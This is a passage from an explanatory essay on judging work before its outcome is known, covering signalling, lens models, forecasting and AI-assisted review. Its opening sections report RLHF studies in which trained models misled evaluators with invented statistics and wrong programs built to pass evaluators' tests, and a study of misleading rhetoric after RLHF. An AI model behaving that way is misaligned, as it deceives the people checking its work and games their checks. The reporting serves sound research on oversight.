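The models' work was correct hardly more often after training than before. On the questions, the evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time would have done better to ignore the argument and toss a coin, which would have been wrong half the time.

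Evaluators made these errors despite putting in effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and few people can read that much in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument in front of them. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

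The programs misled people in almost the opposite way. After training, they were less readable and their logic was more tangled, so evaluators resorted to writing a few tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. Evaluators approved programs that didn't look polished because the training had taught the model to pass the kind of check they used.

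The evaluators also shared many mistakes. Their verdicts on programs correlated 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. Verdicts that reliable could have correlated up to about 0.79 with correctness, so much of what the evaluators agreed on was unrelated to it.

### Did ordinary training cause this?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on whether standard training would have produced such misleading models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they examined the original code and found that the training had cut off the stories after a few hundred tokens. They estimate that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the arguments was never given the story. The model being trained could therefore learn to sound convincing even though it usually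 couldn't learn which answer was right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model. When they gave both models the full story and let the model in training reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The model could now find the right answer, and giving it had become a good way to earn the reward. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. In both setups, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

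The original researchers defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. This fairly describes some human oversight, but the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the shortened stories.

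Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three models. Their results therefore weaken the claim about what RLHF normally does to a model. They don't change the finding about people, who did approve more of the wrong answers when the arguments were more convincing. They also accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people. (Flattery is one way for a model to win such feedback.)

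*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that ratings and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a much larger share than before. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications and true but misleading statements. This doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings, since the training may have improved the responses in other ways.

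### Longer answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how far people trust a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People tended to overestimate how often the answers were right when they read the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

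Voters also seem to prefer longer answers. Wen and colleagues cite work by Singhal and others in which a model trained on users' votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, learned to write long responses of lower quality. They also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are wordy or assertive. Votes alone can't show how much of this is a mistake, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. To separate the effect of presentation from that of content, researchers would need to give voters the same information at different lengths or in different layouts. Arena votes are also a weak check on accuracy, since they often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

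Confident wording has a similar effect. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' usual explanations were a poor guide to their internal estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. When the researchers changed the wording to match those estimates, people's confidence became better calibrated and they told right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Hesitation was useful here because it was related to the chance of error, unlike the lecturer's hesitation, which was an act and gave students no information about the material.

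### When polish is worth trusting

It is reasonable for a reader with little time to judge work partly by its polish, because someone who takes care over a document has often taken care over the work behind it. The experiments that vary polish while keeping the content the same deliberately remove this connection, so they can't show how often it holds in ordinary life.

According to Michael Spence's economic theory of signals, a signal such as polish is informative if able people can produce it more easily than others can. Suppose that half of 100 job applicants are able, and that 60% of the able ones and 20% of the rest write a letter tailored to the job. Then 30 of the 40 tailored letters, or 75%, come from able applicants. If software then makes tailoring take almost no effort, so that 90% of the able applicants and 85% of the others send a tailored letter, only 51% of the tailored letters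 come from able applicants, and an employer who still expects 75% will be badly overconfident.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analysed about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024 on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. A language model scored a large share of the written proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

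Employers had some reason to value tailoring. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal usually tailored it more and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among those hired, an extra three points on the tailoring score went with a chance of that result about 5 percentage points higher. Tailoring was still a weak cue, with a correlation of about 0.11 with the result. The correlation may have been higher across all applicants, because employers had already used tailoring to choose whom to hire.

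In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By spring 2024, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish with five stars. The estimated change for three extra points was about zero, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. The time an applicant spent still predicted the result about as well as before, but employers couldn't see it. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average.

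Employers had noticed the change but seem to have adjusted only partly. They still valued a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's tailoring as much as a $15 price cut, even though tailoring no longer predicted good work.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website in the months around the tool's launch. The correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact an applicant fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell more among employers who had recently hired for the same kind of work. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them from the others. Employers instead gave more weight to applicants' records on the site, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

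It is less clear how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market before ChatGPT to simulate hiring when proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they followed it for only five months after the tool's launch.

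### Scientific papers written with AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar change in research papers. They used word patterns in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, to estimate which ones researchers had written with a language model's help. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

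Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science. But they measure merit by the approval of reviewers, who read the same prose. Complex writing predicted publication in papers written without AI, but reviewers' taste for it could explain that even if it had no connection to the quality of the research. In AI-assisted papers, the relationship reversed. This doesn't suggest that complex prose fooled reviewers, because it would then have helped those papers too. Perhaps reviewers noticed weak science behind the prose, or perhaps they marked down papers that sounded like AI.

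The comparison may also exaggerate the change. Authors who heavily edit a model's text usually escape detection, so the papers that Kusumegi and colleagues identified as AI-assisted probably came disproportionately from less careful authors. Long words and sentences are also only one part of good writing, and a clear, simple paper would count as less complex even if its author had worked hard on it.

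Reviewers will have less time to look past the writing if the number of papers keeps growing. Researchers who started using language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who had not, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, just as the employers relied more on work histories.

### Which judges are most easily misled?

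Polish has the largest effect when people lack the knowledge or time to check the substance. An irrelevant equation raised ratings among people with degrees in the humanities or education but not among those with scientific training. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, even paid and motivated readers accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers after training, because the story was too long to read in the three minutes they had. By contrast, the mathematicians, who could check short proofs line by line, rejected every argument with a serious error.

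Some errors are also easier to notice than others. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. Logically invalid explanations were less credible and so less effective. A reader can catch a faulty inference on the page but usually has to look elsewhere to discover that a factual claim is false. This suggests that polish is more dangerous in a research proposal that depends on claims about earlier results than in a short derivation with every step written out.

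Warnings may help, at least when they describe a specific mistake. According to bioCEED News' *recommanded article* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues report success in telling students that effortful classes can feel less productive than they are. A general warning that AI writes smoothly may be less useful, because it doesn't tell a judge which smooth answers are wrong and could make people distrust good and bad work alike. Matching a model's wording to its confidence avoids this problem only if its confidence is related to its accuracy.

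Extra time should help most when a judge can use it to check something. The correct answers for the stories came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could presumably have caught many of the model's false arguments. But Wen and colleagues did not give some evaluators more time than others, so we can't tell from their experiment how many errors extra time would have prevented. For the programs, more time on the same simple tests would probably have changed little, because the model had learned to write wrong programs that passed them.

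## When is a step's value visible at the time?

Extra time helps a judge only if there is useful evidence to find. People sometimes misjudge a step because the facts they can see don't settle the outcome, so even an ideal judge would often be wrong. Other times they overlook informative facts or give them the wrong weight. You can't tell these apart from a success rate alone, because someone who is right 60% of the time may be making excellent use of weak evidence or poor use of strong evidence.

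### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates these two causes. Researchers collect many cases and record the cues, the judge's forecast and the outcome for each. They then find the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the outcomes, and another that best fits the judge's forecasts. The correlation r between forecasts and outcomes is

r = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

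| Term | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rₑ (predictability) | Correlation between the outcomes and the sum that best fits them | 0.6 |
| Rₛ (consistency) | Correlation between the judge's forecasts and the sum that best fits them | 0.8 |
| G (matching) | Correlation between the two sums, which is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the best formula | 0.9 |
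| C (unmodelled knowledge) | Correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the forecasts that the sums miss | 0.1 |

C is positive if, for example, a grant reviewer marks down a laboratory for being badly run, and the researchers hadn't recorded this as a cue. With the numbers in the table,

r = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 + 0.048 = 0.48

A formula that applied the judge's own weights identically every time would reach a correlation of G × Rₑ = 0.54. It would lose the 0.048 that comes from unmodelled knowledge but gain 0.108 from consistency. Using the best weights would raise the correlation to 0.60, the maximum for any weighted sum of these cues.

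If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, the judge would pick the better of two cases about 66% of the time, the copy 68% and the best formula 70%. Matching the best formula would therefore remove only about one in seven of this judge's mistakes, because the rest occur when the cues don't fully predict the outcome.

In this example, the judge would beat the copy if C were above 0.225, because the judge's extra knowledge would then outweigh the judge's inconsistency.

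Rₑ depends on which cues the researchers recorded. If they left out the one that matters, Rₑ will be low even if someone could have foreseen the outcome. Rₑ can also be too high if researchers fit many weights to few cases.

### How well judges use the cues

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The table uses this working paper. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) used 31 studies. It left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, since people often get neither at work.

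| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth, all tasks | Karelaia and Hogarth, tasks without learning | Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' correlation with outcomes (r) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Predictability (Rₑ) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Unmodelled knowledge (C) | 0.05 | 0.09 | – |
| Formula copying the judge (G × Rₑ) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

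In these studies, judges were much less accurate than the cues allowed, partly because they weighted the cues poorly and partly because they were inconsistent. Formulas fitted to their judgments were more accurate on average than the judges themselves, as statistical rules often were in medicine. But outcomes in these tasks were probably easier to predict than those of most decisions about unfinished work. About four-fifths of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks were laboratory experiments, and most had only two or three cues. Average matching fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when there were more than three.

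Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no relationship between how predictable a task was and how well judges weighted its cues. A poor record in an unpredictable field is therefore weak evidence that the people in it reason badly.

In psychology, much of the error does seem to come from the judges. Kaufmann and colleagues report that forecasts in the field correlated only 0.22 with outcomes, although the cues could have supported a correlation of about 0.68. The judges were fairly consistent (0.79), but their weights matched the best ones poorly (0.38). These averages come from few tasks. The doctors who examined Hodgkin's biopsies apparently had a similar problem. In the Nigerian business plan competition, however, no method predicted success well, so better judges might not have helped much.

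### When can people trust their intuition?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that people develop trustworthy intuition only if the surroundings are regular enough to provide valid cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

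Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe research on nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A sick infant soon gets worse or tests positive, so nurses can learn from each case. Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses suspected an infection that wasn't there.

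Stock picking fails the regularity condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price. A trader can get prompt feedback for decades without finding a reliable cue, and may mistake a few lucky years for skill.

The same person can have good intuition about one question and poor intuition about another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than they predict hail. Programmers learn within minutes whether a change passes its tests, but they may never hear that its design slowed down a colleague two years later. We should therefore expect them to have better intuitions about whether code will run than about how hard it will be to maintain.

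People can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Learning the outcome isn't always enough, either. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, practice raised the average correlation between people's judgments and outcomes by 0.18, from about 0.41. But they found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgment improved this learning. Perhaps a single outcome, which may be due to luck, doesn't show people which cue they misread. The comparison is weak, though, because only ten of the tasks gave learners no feedback at all.

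Kahneman and Klein's conditions are hard to test if the only evidence that a field is unpredictable is that its experts do badly. The two psychologists conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because the political experts Philip Tetlock studied failed at it. But experts can also fail by misusing informative cues. Simple formulas that extended recent trends predicted better than those experts, so the events were at least partly predictable.

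### Why distance from the result matters

Predictability usually falls as more work separates a step from its result. Suppose a project's quality at each stage has a correlation of 0.8 with its quality at the stage before, and earlier stages have no further effect. Someone who knows exactly how good the project is now can predict its quality one stage later with a correlation of 0.8, three stages later with a correlation of 0.51 (0.8³), and five stages later with a correlation of 0.33. With no change in skill, that person's chance of picking which of two projects will be better at that later stage falls from 80% to 67% and then to 61%.

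The accuracy of a prediction depends on how much can happen in the meantime to change the result, not only on how far away the result is. In Europe, predicting that next July will be warmer than next January is safer than predicting that Friday will be warmer than Thursday.

### Taste-Bench

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how horizon affects AI models. Their benchmark, Taste-Bench, contains 502 choices between two directions partway through an AI agent's work, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. Its labels come from outcomes, unlike those of the similarly named TASTE. A model gets the task, the work so far and the two options, but nothing that happened afterwards.

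Pan and colleagues found these choices in records of finished work. For 172 questions, they compared a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same task at the point where the two diverged. The other 330 each come from a single attempt in which an agent took one direction, ran into a failure and then succeeded with another.

In one of these single attempts, an agent had to find the formula that produced a column of numbers, Y, from five variables. It had worked out that Y was close to 1/X4 and that the remainder was strongly related to X3. It could either look for a straight-line relationship with X3 or try functions such as sine and cosine. It tried straight lines first, which failed, and then found that Y = 1/X4 + cos(X3). A sharp observer might have guessed the cosine, because the remainder ranged from 0.541 to 1.000, almost exactly the range of the cosine of numbers from 0 to 1.

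Pan and colleagues asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%. The best of the 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged across the two fields. It got about 65% of individual answers right, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also had another model, GPT-5.5, judge how far ahead someone would need to see before the right choice became clear.

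| What makes the right choice clear | Questions | Average accuracy of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already visible | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Several visible hints taken together | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The first observation after the choice | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| More work, such as a completed test | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Accuracy fell steeply with horizon, and on the most distant group the models did no better than guessing. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 210 questions wrong, but 125 of those were labeled as answerable from the visible facts. If the horizon labels are right, most of its mistakes came from misusing the available evidence rather than from lacking evidence.

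GPT-5.5 had the right answer when it assigned the labels, so hindsight may have made the visible evidence look clearer than it was. The model may also have been more likely to call the evidence sufficient when the reasoning was of a kind models do well, which would exaggerate the fall in accuracy.

Pan and colleagues ran two models at three levels of reasoning effort and found that longer reasoning did not help. From the lowest level to the highest, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol (interval −3.2 to 2.8) and by 2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna (−1.6 to 6.0). Both models reasoned longest about the questions that needed more work, and did worst on them. We would expect extra reasoning not to help where the deciding facts didn't exist yet, but it also made no clear difference where those facts were visible.

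Some of the missing skill seems to be learnable. Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model on explanations written by a copy of itself with access to the right answers. The model's accuracy on software tasks it had not seen rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. The visible facts must have contained information that the model had not been using, unless it only learned patterns in how the questions were written.

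### How hard are the questions, and how good are the labels?

Taste-Bench probably understates how well models choose in ordinary work. Pan and colleagues removed every question that four other models could all answer from the wording of the options alone. This keeps models from guessing the answer from the wording, but it excludes choices where the better option simply looks better. The questions from single attempts are also hard because an AI agent had already chosen wrongly in each, and other models may tend to make the same mistakes.

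The labels also depend partly on luck, because each direction usually has only one recorded result. Suppose one direction would succeed 70% of the time and the other 40%. When one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the chance that the success came from the better direction is

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 78%

A judge who knew the true long-run value of both directions would disagree with the label in the remaining 22% of such cases. Pan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by rejecting cases where the difference came mainly from luck, crashes or careless execution.

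Two human reviewers checked 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. After reading summaries of what happened in each direction, they agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgments (98.8%) where they had a clear preference. In the other 28, they thought neither direction was clearly better or that the choice didn't explain the result. They therefore supported the label in 85% of all 200 judgments.

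The reviewers had also chosen a direction for each question before they saw the outcomes. The share of correct choices would show how well people can judge such steps in advance, but Pan and colleagues do not report it.

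## What makes these judgments more accurate?

Although people can't know facts that don't exist yet, they can often make better use of the facts they have. The simplest way is to ask several people instead of one.

### Averaging

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis used 863 experts' forecasts of the results of seven large randomised experiments. A single expert picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time. The average forecast of ten experts was right about 82% of the time, and that of 30 experts 86%. These figures cover 161 pairs of policies, but many pairs share a policy, so they provide less evidence than 161 independent pairs would.

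Averaging people's forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors they share. One experiment in Sweden compared two ways of increasing Covid-19 vaccination, and found that a payment of about $24 worked better than information about the vaccine. Only 55% of individual experts predicted this result, but the average forecast of nearly every group of 30 did. The groups were right because the average forecast across all the experts favoured the payment. If it had favoured information, larger groups would have been wrong more often than smaller ones.

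Suppose n judges rate the same work and the correlation between any two judges is ρ. Averaging them reduces random variation as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The 15 practitioners who predicted web-page tests had a correlation of about 0.54, so together they were worth only 1.8 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, they would have been worth 6.3. Recruiting more people like them would hardly have helped, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.9. Two judges with a correlation of 0.1 are already worth 1.8. (Judges can also agree because they are all right, which does no harm, but these practitioners' majority vote was no better than chance.)

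A weaker judge who makes different mistakes can therefore be worth adding, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes of AI forecasters. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different AI models forecast more accurately after reviewing one another's forecasts, but copies of the same model did not. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a security flaw that did not exist, even though some of them were assigned to look for objections.

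### Training, teams and selection

The Good Judgment Project tested ways to improve forecasters in a two-year tournament on world events, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning online.

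The project also called the 60 best forecasters from the first year superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. These scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always answers "50%" to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
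| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training made forecasts slightly more accurate, and teamwork helped more. Forecasting later helped at least as much. Untrained people working alone were about as accurate in the last week as superforecasters were in the first. A reviewer who must decide today doesn't get that benefit.

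The superforecasters weren't assigned at random, so their lead combines skill, good teammates and effort. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.8 for all forecasters that year, so they could respond to more news. But the best forecasters of the first year did not slip back towards the average in the second, which suggests that their early success wasn't just luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) also reports that differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time.

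To select good judges, an organisation needs a record of their past judgments and the outcomes. The tournament's questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, whereas a research programme may take ten years. Short records are also misleading. Someone who answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a one-in-four chance of getting at least 12 (60%) right. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* concludes from a handful of studies that even the best forecasters seem only slightly better than experts in the subject.

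### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. A planner finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and places the new project within that range. Suppose half of past railway projects cost at least 20% more than estimated and a fifth cost at least 60% more. A new railway estimated at £100 million would then need a budget of £120 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance.

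The UK made this procedure compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 later transport projects with 50 public projects from an earlier government review. The average overrun was 38% in the earlier projects and 5% in the later ones. Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose planners had not used the procedure. In the UK, 62% of projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%, while in the US 53% did, against a target of 70%.

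This is good evidence that British budgets became more realistic on average, but it doesn't prove that the procedure was responsible. The earlier review covered other kinds of public project as well as transport, and Park's data leave out cancelled projects and cost increases during early planning. Individual budgets were still often far off, ranging from 58% under to 176% over. Adding the same percentage to every estimate corrects the average error but doesn't help identify which projects will go wrong.

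*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable results for the method, with exceptions. One difficulty is choosing which group of past projects to use for comparison. A broad group such as roads includes many projects that vary widely, while a narrower group may contain too few to be reliable. The review also describes a study of 57 hydropower projects in which the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen) describes a case in which reference class forecasting made estimates less accurate.

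### Scoring each part separately

A reviewer can rate each feature of a proposal and let a fixed formula combine the ratings, instead of giving one overall impression. The studies of Hodgkin's disease and of inventions support using a formula. They don't show that rating each feature makes reviewers more accurate if the reviewers then choose the overall score themselves, because they can still weigh the features inconsistently.

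A formula also can't settle every kind of disagreement. Fixed weights would remove the disagreements among the *TASTE* researchers that came from weighing novelty or feasibility differently. But researchers who disagreed about how the work would turn out would still enter different predictions on the form. And if the form covers the wrong features, reviewers may agree more without becoming more accurate.

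### Help from AI

AI help can make people more accurate, depending on what it shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote 80.6% and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

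Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, which implies that they got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. When Jain and colleagues added the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. As people gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

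Programmers had more trouble judging AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a result breaks a stated rule. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Plain-English explanations did not improve their judgments overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and made programmers more confident than no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). The assertions came from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the experiment shows how easily people miss errors when they occur.

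In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people understood code equally well with and without AI help, scoring 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. Both groups scored so high that the experiment could have missed a benefit on harder code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with or without a review by GPT-4. Those who had the AI's review found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and looked mainly at the places it had pointed out.

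AI help has looked more promising in forecasting. *AI-augmented predictions*, a 2024 study, reports that people were 41% more accurate with an AI assistant, and 29% more accurate with a deliberately flawed one, than with a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. Both figures exclude one question with extreme results.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a newer pilot, suggests that how people use a model matters. Participants forecast real events, and Ming afterwards grouped those with AI access by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering "50%" gives 25.

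| Forecasters | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone | – | 5.5 |

People who used the AI to check a guess may have looked for agreement instead of testing it. But the styles were not randomly assigned, and the two groups with the most striking results had nine people each. The best group also scored higher on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility, so others who copy its method might not do as well.

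A person can improve with AI help and still do worse than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people's accuracy rose from about 56% to 70% after they consulted a now outdated model that was right 75% of the time on its own. This problem is likely to grow as models improve. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable given how much teamwork helped in the tournament.

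Widespread use of one model could also make people's errors more alike. If that raised the correlation between 15 judges' errors from 0.1 to 0.5, the group would be worth 1.9 independent judges instead of 6.3. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites evidence that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but the group less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), however, found no detectable spread of AI errors to forecasters on the website Metaculus, who are unusually experienced. A simple precaution is to have judges record their own judgments before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues note that this can also reduce overreliance on the model.

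### When to run a pilot

Sometimes it is better to try a step on a small scale than to keep reading about it. One of the incorrect assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment was meant to check a function that lists the numbers two lists share, without repeats. The assertion looks plausible, but anyone who runs it on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] will immediately see that it rejects the right answer.

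A pilot is worth running if it reduces the expected loss from choosing wrongly by more than it costs. Suppose a company must choose between two designs, and the better one would earn $100,000 more. Its reviewers pick the better design 60% of the time, so their expected loss is 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000. A $12,000 pilot that identifies the better design 90% of the time would reduce that loss to $10,000. The total, including the pilot, would be $22,000, which is $18,000 less than the expected loss without it.

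| Situation | Expected loss from inspection | Expected loss with the pilot, plus its cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $40,000 | $22,000 | Pilot |
| Reviewers are right 85% of the time | $15,000 | $22,000 | Inspection |
| Designs differ by only $20,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | Inspection |
| Pilot is right only 65% of the time | $40,000 | $47,000 | Inspection |

The last row describes the main danger when the horizon is long. A pilot measures early results, which may be a poor guide to later ones. Highly novel papers, for example, had no clear advantage in citations until their fourth year, so a two-year trial of novel research could favour the wrong projects. A pilot is also wasted if people ignore its result, as many forecasters of the Pakistani phone-message trial seem to have done.

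### Letting judges decline

Judges can also raise their accuracy by declining to give a verdict when they feel unsure. Suppose a judge gets 60 of 100 steps right, including 38 of the 50 they felt confident about. Declining the other 50 would raise accuracy from 60% to 76%. But if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, only about 30 of the 50 confident verdicts will be right, so accuracy will still be about 60% and half the steps will have no verdict.

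Confidence sometimes predicts accuracy. Jain and colleagues could divide the work between people and AI because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were also well calibrated overall, though events they called certain in the early days of a question happened only about 70% of the time. In *Confirmation bias*, people without AI help were right 55% of the time overall and 60% when they felt they weren't just guessing, a difference that could be due to chance.

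The web-page practitioners, by contrast, were no more accurate when they felt confident. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were roughly as confident about incorrect assertions as about correct ones, so letting them decline when unsure would probably not have stopped them from accepting many incorrect assertions. Poor explanations could make this worse by giving people the confidence to answer when they should decline.

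An organisation can test its judges on past cases with known outcomes before it allows them to decline to judge a case. When a judge declines, a second judge may help if the first lacked relevant knowledge. If the facts that would settle the case don't exist yet, the organisation has to choose between running a pilot and accepting the risk.
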